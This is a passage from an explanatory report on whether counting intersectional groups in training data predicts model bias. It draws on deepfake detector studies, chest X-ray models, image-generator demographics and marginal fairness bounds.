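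Lin and colleagues think the false positives for light-skinned people probably come from the group's scarcity. But fewer than 1% of the pictures were labeled light, although many of the real faces come from film and celebrity pages, where pale skin is common. The label may therefore reflect unusually bright photographs as much as unusually pale skin, and such photographs could be hard to classify for reasons unrelated to the number of examples.

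The test of light-skinned people is also small. All 12 published false positive rates for light-skinned men correspond to whole numbers of errors out of 322, and those for light-skinned women to whole numbers out of 391. With one detector, the rate was 18.9% for light-skinned women and 16.6% for medium-skinned women, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With another, the rates were 30.7% and 18.7%, a difference much harder to attribute to chance.

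Ezeakunne and colleagues describe the pattern differently, writing that earlier detectors produce the most false positives for dark-skinned women and men. In Lin and colleagues' table, dark-skinned women have the most false positives with one detector, EfficientNet-B4. Ezeakunne and colleagues cite a second rate in support, 22.8%, but the table lists that rate for light-skinned women.

Their own detector shows how much the gap can change while the dataset stays the same. During training, their method searches for ways of dividing the groups that make the detector's losses as unequal as possible. It then penalises cues that work for only some of these divisions, and directly penalises differences in false positives. The largest gap between intersectional groups, in either false positives or fakes caught, was 1.5 percentage points, compared with between 6 and 21 points for Lin and colleagues'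 12 detectors.

In a smaller run, Ezeakunne and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately. Showing the detector each group equally often, without adding any photographs, reduced the largest gap only from 17.2 points to 14.3, while the full method reduced it to 6.5. When they added the penalty for unequal false positives without the penalty on cues, the detector labelled every picture as fake, which gave every group the same false positive rate of 100%.

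Adding images of every group did not reliably help either. Lin and colleagues trained the 12 detectors on a fifth of the training data and then on all of it, which gave each group about five times as many images. The largest gap between groups narrowed for seven detectors and widened for five.

### Medical images

In a medical image dataset, a large group can have few cases of the disease a model has to find. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) tested models on 78,946 chest X-ray studies with 40 possible findings. The 13 rarest findings had between 48 and 454 positive cases each. If Black women made up 10% of the patients, an auditor would expect only about five of the 48 cases of the rarest finding to be among them.

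*CLARiTy* (2025) gives counts beside results for four age bands in a test set of 25,595 chest X-rays.

| Age | Test images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 75 and over | 550 | 0.814 |
| 60 to 74 | 5,412 | 0.812 |
| Under 40 | 8,411 | 0.770 |
| 40 to 59 | 11,222 | 0.821 |

The rank correlation between small size and low AUC is 0.2, but four groups are far too few to establish a relationship. Flagging the smallest age band would have raised a false alarm and missed the under-40s, whose lower score the paper attributes to the rarity of several diseases at that age. The table counts test images by a single attribute, so it is only indirect evidence about intersectional groups in training data.

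Intersectional results show that a broad group's count and error rate can both mislead. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) measured underdiagnosis, the share of ill patients whom a model declares healthy, in a large X-ray collection. The gaps were wider between intersectional groups than between groups defined by a single attribute, and Black women were among those with markedly higher rates. But the study also found a marked gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80, although the collection had similar numbers of images for the two groups (49,353 and 53,935).

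*Evaluate underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis bias of deep learning model* (2023) examined overdiagnosis of glaucoma, an eye disease. The model wrongly diagnosed healthy Black and non-Black people at similar rates, so an audit by race alone would have found no disparity in this error. Within the Black group, it wrongly diagnosed older adults more often than younger ones.

*CheXclusion* (2020), a study of X-ray models trained on three public collections, warns that simply adding patients from an underrepresented group may not protect that group from higher error.

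### What single attributes reveal about intersections

Many datasets come with totals for women and for Black people but not for Black women. An auditor might estimate the share of Black women by multiplying the share of women by the share of Black people, which assumes that gender and race are independent in the dataset.

Wei and colleagues' study of generated faces shows how wrong this can be. They compared the number of young Black women each image generator produced with the number expected from its overall shares of young people, women and Black people. The comparison covers the four generators that produced more than a handful of Black faces, with 1,000 images from each.

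| Generator | Women | Black people | Young Black women expected | Young Black women found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 36.0% | 8.8% | 25 | 19 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 17.2% | 13.9% | 23 | 6 |
| Qwen-Image | 12.7% | 20.1% | 21 | 17 |
| Wan2.1 | 47.2% | 20.0% | 93 | 64 |

The other four generators produced no young Black women, but they produced almost no Black people at all, so an audit of race alone would have revealed the problem. Wei and colleagues identify FLUX, Stable Diffusion and Qwen-Image as the generators that produced fewer young Black women than their separate shares of young people, Black people and women imply. They treat Wan2.1 as the exception because young Black women made up 6.4% of its images, above their 5.3% estimate of the world share, but it still produced about 30% fewer than its own shares imply. With 1,000 images per generator, the shortfalls for FLUX and Qwen-Image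 could be due to chance, but those for Stable Diffusion and Wan2.1 are unlikely to be.

These are counts of people in generated pictures, not error rates. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, asked when single-attribute results limit how unequal a model's treatment of intersectional groups can be. They measure the gap between groups a and a′ as

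u = |log(P(ŷ | a) / P(ŷ | a′))|,

where P(ŷ | a) is the share of group a to whom the model gives the answer ŷ. Let u* be the largest gap between any two intersectional groups, and u₁*, u₂* and so on the largest gaps for each attribute separately. They prove that

u* ≤ u₁* + u₂* + …

if the attributes are independent of one another both in the population and among the people who get the same answer. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying ratios, so the single-attribute ratios multiply.

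Error rates combine in the same way if gender and skin tone are independent both in the test set and among the errors. For example, a model might have an error rate of 15% overall, 18% for women, 12% for men, 20% for darker-skinned people and 10% for lighter-skinned people. The rate for darker-skinned women would then be 18% × 20% / 15% = 24%, and the rate for lighter-skinned men would be 12% × 10% / 15% = 8%. The rate for darker-skinned women is three times the rate for lighter-skinned men because the gender ratio of 1.5 is multiplied by the skin-tone ratio of 2.

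The method works well for Microsoft's 2017 gender classifier, predicting an error rate of about 22% for darker-skinned women, close to the measured 20.8%. It fails for the British police's face search. At a threshold of 0.80, it predicts false positives in about 3% of searches for Black men, but the measured rate was 0.4%.

Molina and Loiseau write that their independence conditions are almost never satisfied by chance. They also prove limits that don't require these conditions and that hold for all but a chosen fraction of the comparisons between people, but they describe these limits as "not very effective". On US census data with eight attributes, the simple sum of gaps reasonably approximated the true largest gap. They suggest improving this estimate by measuring combinations of attributes directly wherever the data has enough people. An image auditor could, for example, measure every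 combination of gender and skin tone and estimate only the combinations that also involve age.

### Which groups to count and how to treat small ones

The size of a group also depends on how finely researchers divide people. In *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) trained six kinds of model, five of them designed to make results fairer, on US census records. They labelled Asian and Pacific Islander people as one group, as two, or as more than ten, such as Hmong and Cambodian. They always measured fairness on the finest groups, but training with the finest labels did not always give those groups the most equal results. They recommend testing on the finest groups available and choosing the training labels by experiment.

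They also tested whether a small group can benefit from other groups' data. They trained a separate model on each group, using the same number of people each time, and measured each model's AUC (as a percentage) on Black women.

| Prediction | Trained on Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 75 | 77 | 75 | 76 |
| Public health insurance | 74 | 71 | 73 | 72 |
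| Long journey to work | 67 | 63 | 64 | 59 |

For income, it mattered little whose records the model learned from, so a shortage of Black women would do little harm if the dataset had plenty of other people. For insurance, a mixture of Black men and white women was almost as useful as data from Black women. For journeys to work, no mixture fully replaced data from Black women. The latent separation hypothesis similarly suggests that a group's share of an image dataset matters less when the model represents its pictures much like those of other groups.

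An auditor could use such an experiment to decide which small groups to worry about. But Wang and colleagues warn that relying too much on similar groups can hide what is particular to people at an intersection. They are also wary of adding synthetic faces to small groups, because digitally changing a face's race can resemble blackface.

The share of positive labels in a group may predict high error better than the group's size. Wang and colleagues ranked groups by the share of members with a positive label, such as a high income, and then by the model's recall, which is the share of those positive cases it found. In one comparison, the two rankings were significantly correlated for five of the six models, including four designed for fairness. Recall tended to be lower in groups where positive cases were less common. The data came from census tables, so the result may not hold for images,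 but it suggests that a dataset audit should count the labels within each group as well as the people.

### The best case for dataset audits

A dataset audit can reveal that a group has no images at all. *FairReL* (2026) divided the people in four deepfake datasets into six groups by gender and race, and some groups were missing from some of the datasets. Nobody can measure the error rate for a missing group without new photographs, or infer it from a good average score on the other groups.

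The warning also comes before training, when a developer can still change the dataset. In *FairForensics* (2026), detectors trained on data balanced across intersectional groups were fairer than those trained on unbalanced data, and they remained fairer when the mix of people in the test set changed. An early warning can therefore lead to useful changes in the dataset even if the rarest group does not always have the highest error.

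Flagging a group by mistake need not do much harm. If the developer responds by collecting a few hundred test photographs of the group, the result is at worst a more precise error rate for a group that the model serves well. Collecting these photographs is especially useful when the test set is a random part of the same collection as the training set, because a group that is rare in training will then be rare in testing too.

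Counts other than group size can also help predict a model's bias. CLIP associates some words more strongly with one gender than others, and the gender split of the LAION-400M images captioned with each word predicted much of this variation. No one has yet shown this for intersectional groups.

### The best case for relying on model audits

Models trained on the same dataset can have their highest error on different groups, so no single ranking of the training groups can predict the results for every model. Among Lin and colleagues' detectors, EfficientNet-B4 had the most false positives on dark-skinned women, while most of the others had the most on light-skinned women. Lin and colleagues also attached a small classifier to CLIP and trained it on the same faces, and its largest gap between intersectional groups was only 2.0 percentage points.

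Counts also don't show which kind of error matters. A website could remove a real photograph that was labelled as fake, while a missed fake could let an impersonation spread. The first error was more common for light-skinned women and the second for dark-skinned women, so an auditor has to measure both and decide which does more harm in the planned use.

A shortage may cause no visible harm. In the WIDER-FAIR experiments, leaving Indian faces out of the training data did not reduce the detection of Indian faces. An auditor who flagged them as missing would have raised a false alarm, and only testing the model could have shown this.

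Buyers and regulators often cannot see a product's training data, but they can test the product on labelled photographs, as *Gender Shades* did with three commercial classifiers. The test has to include enough people from each intersectional group and use the same threshold as the real system, or it can miss disparities.
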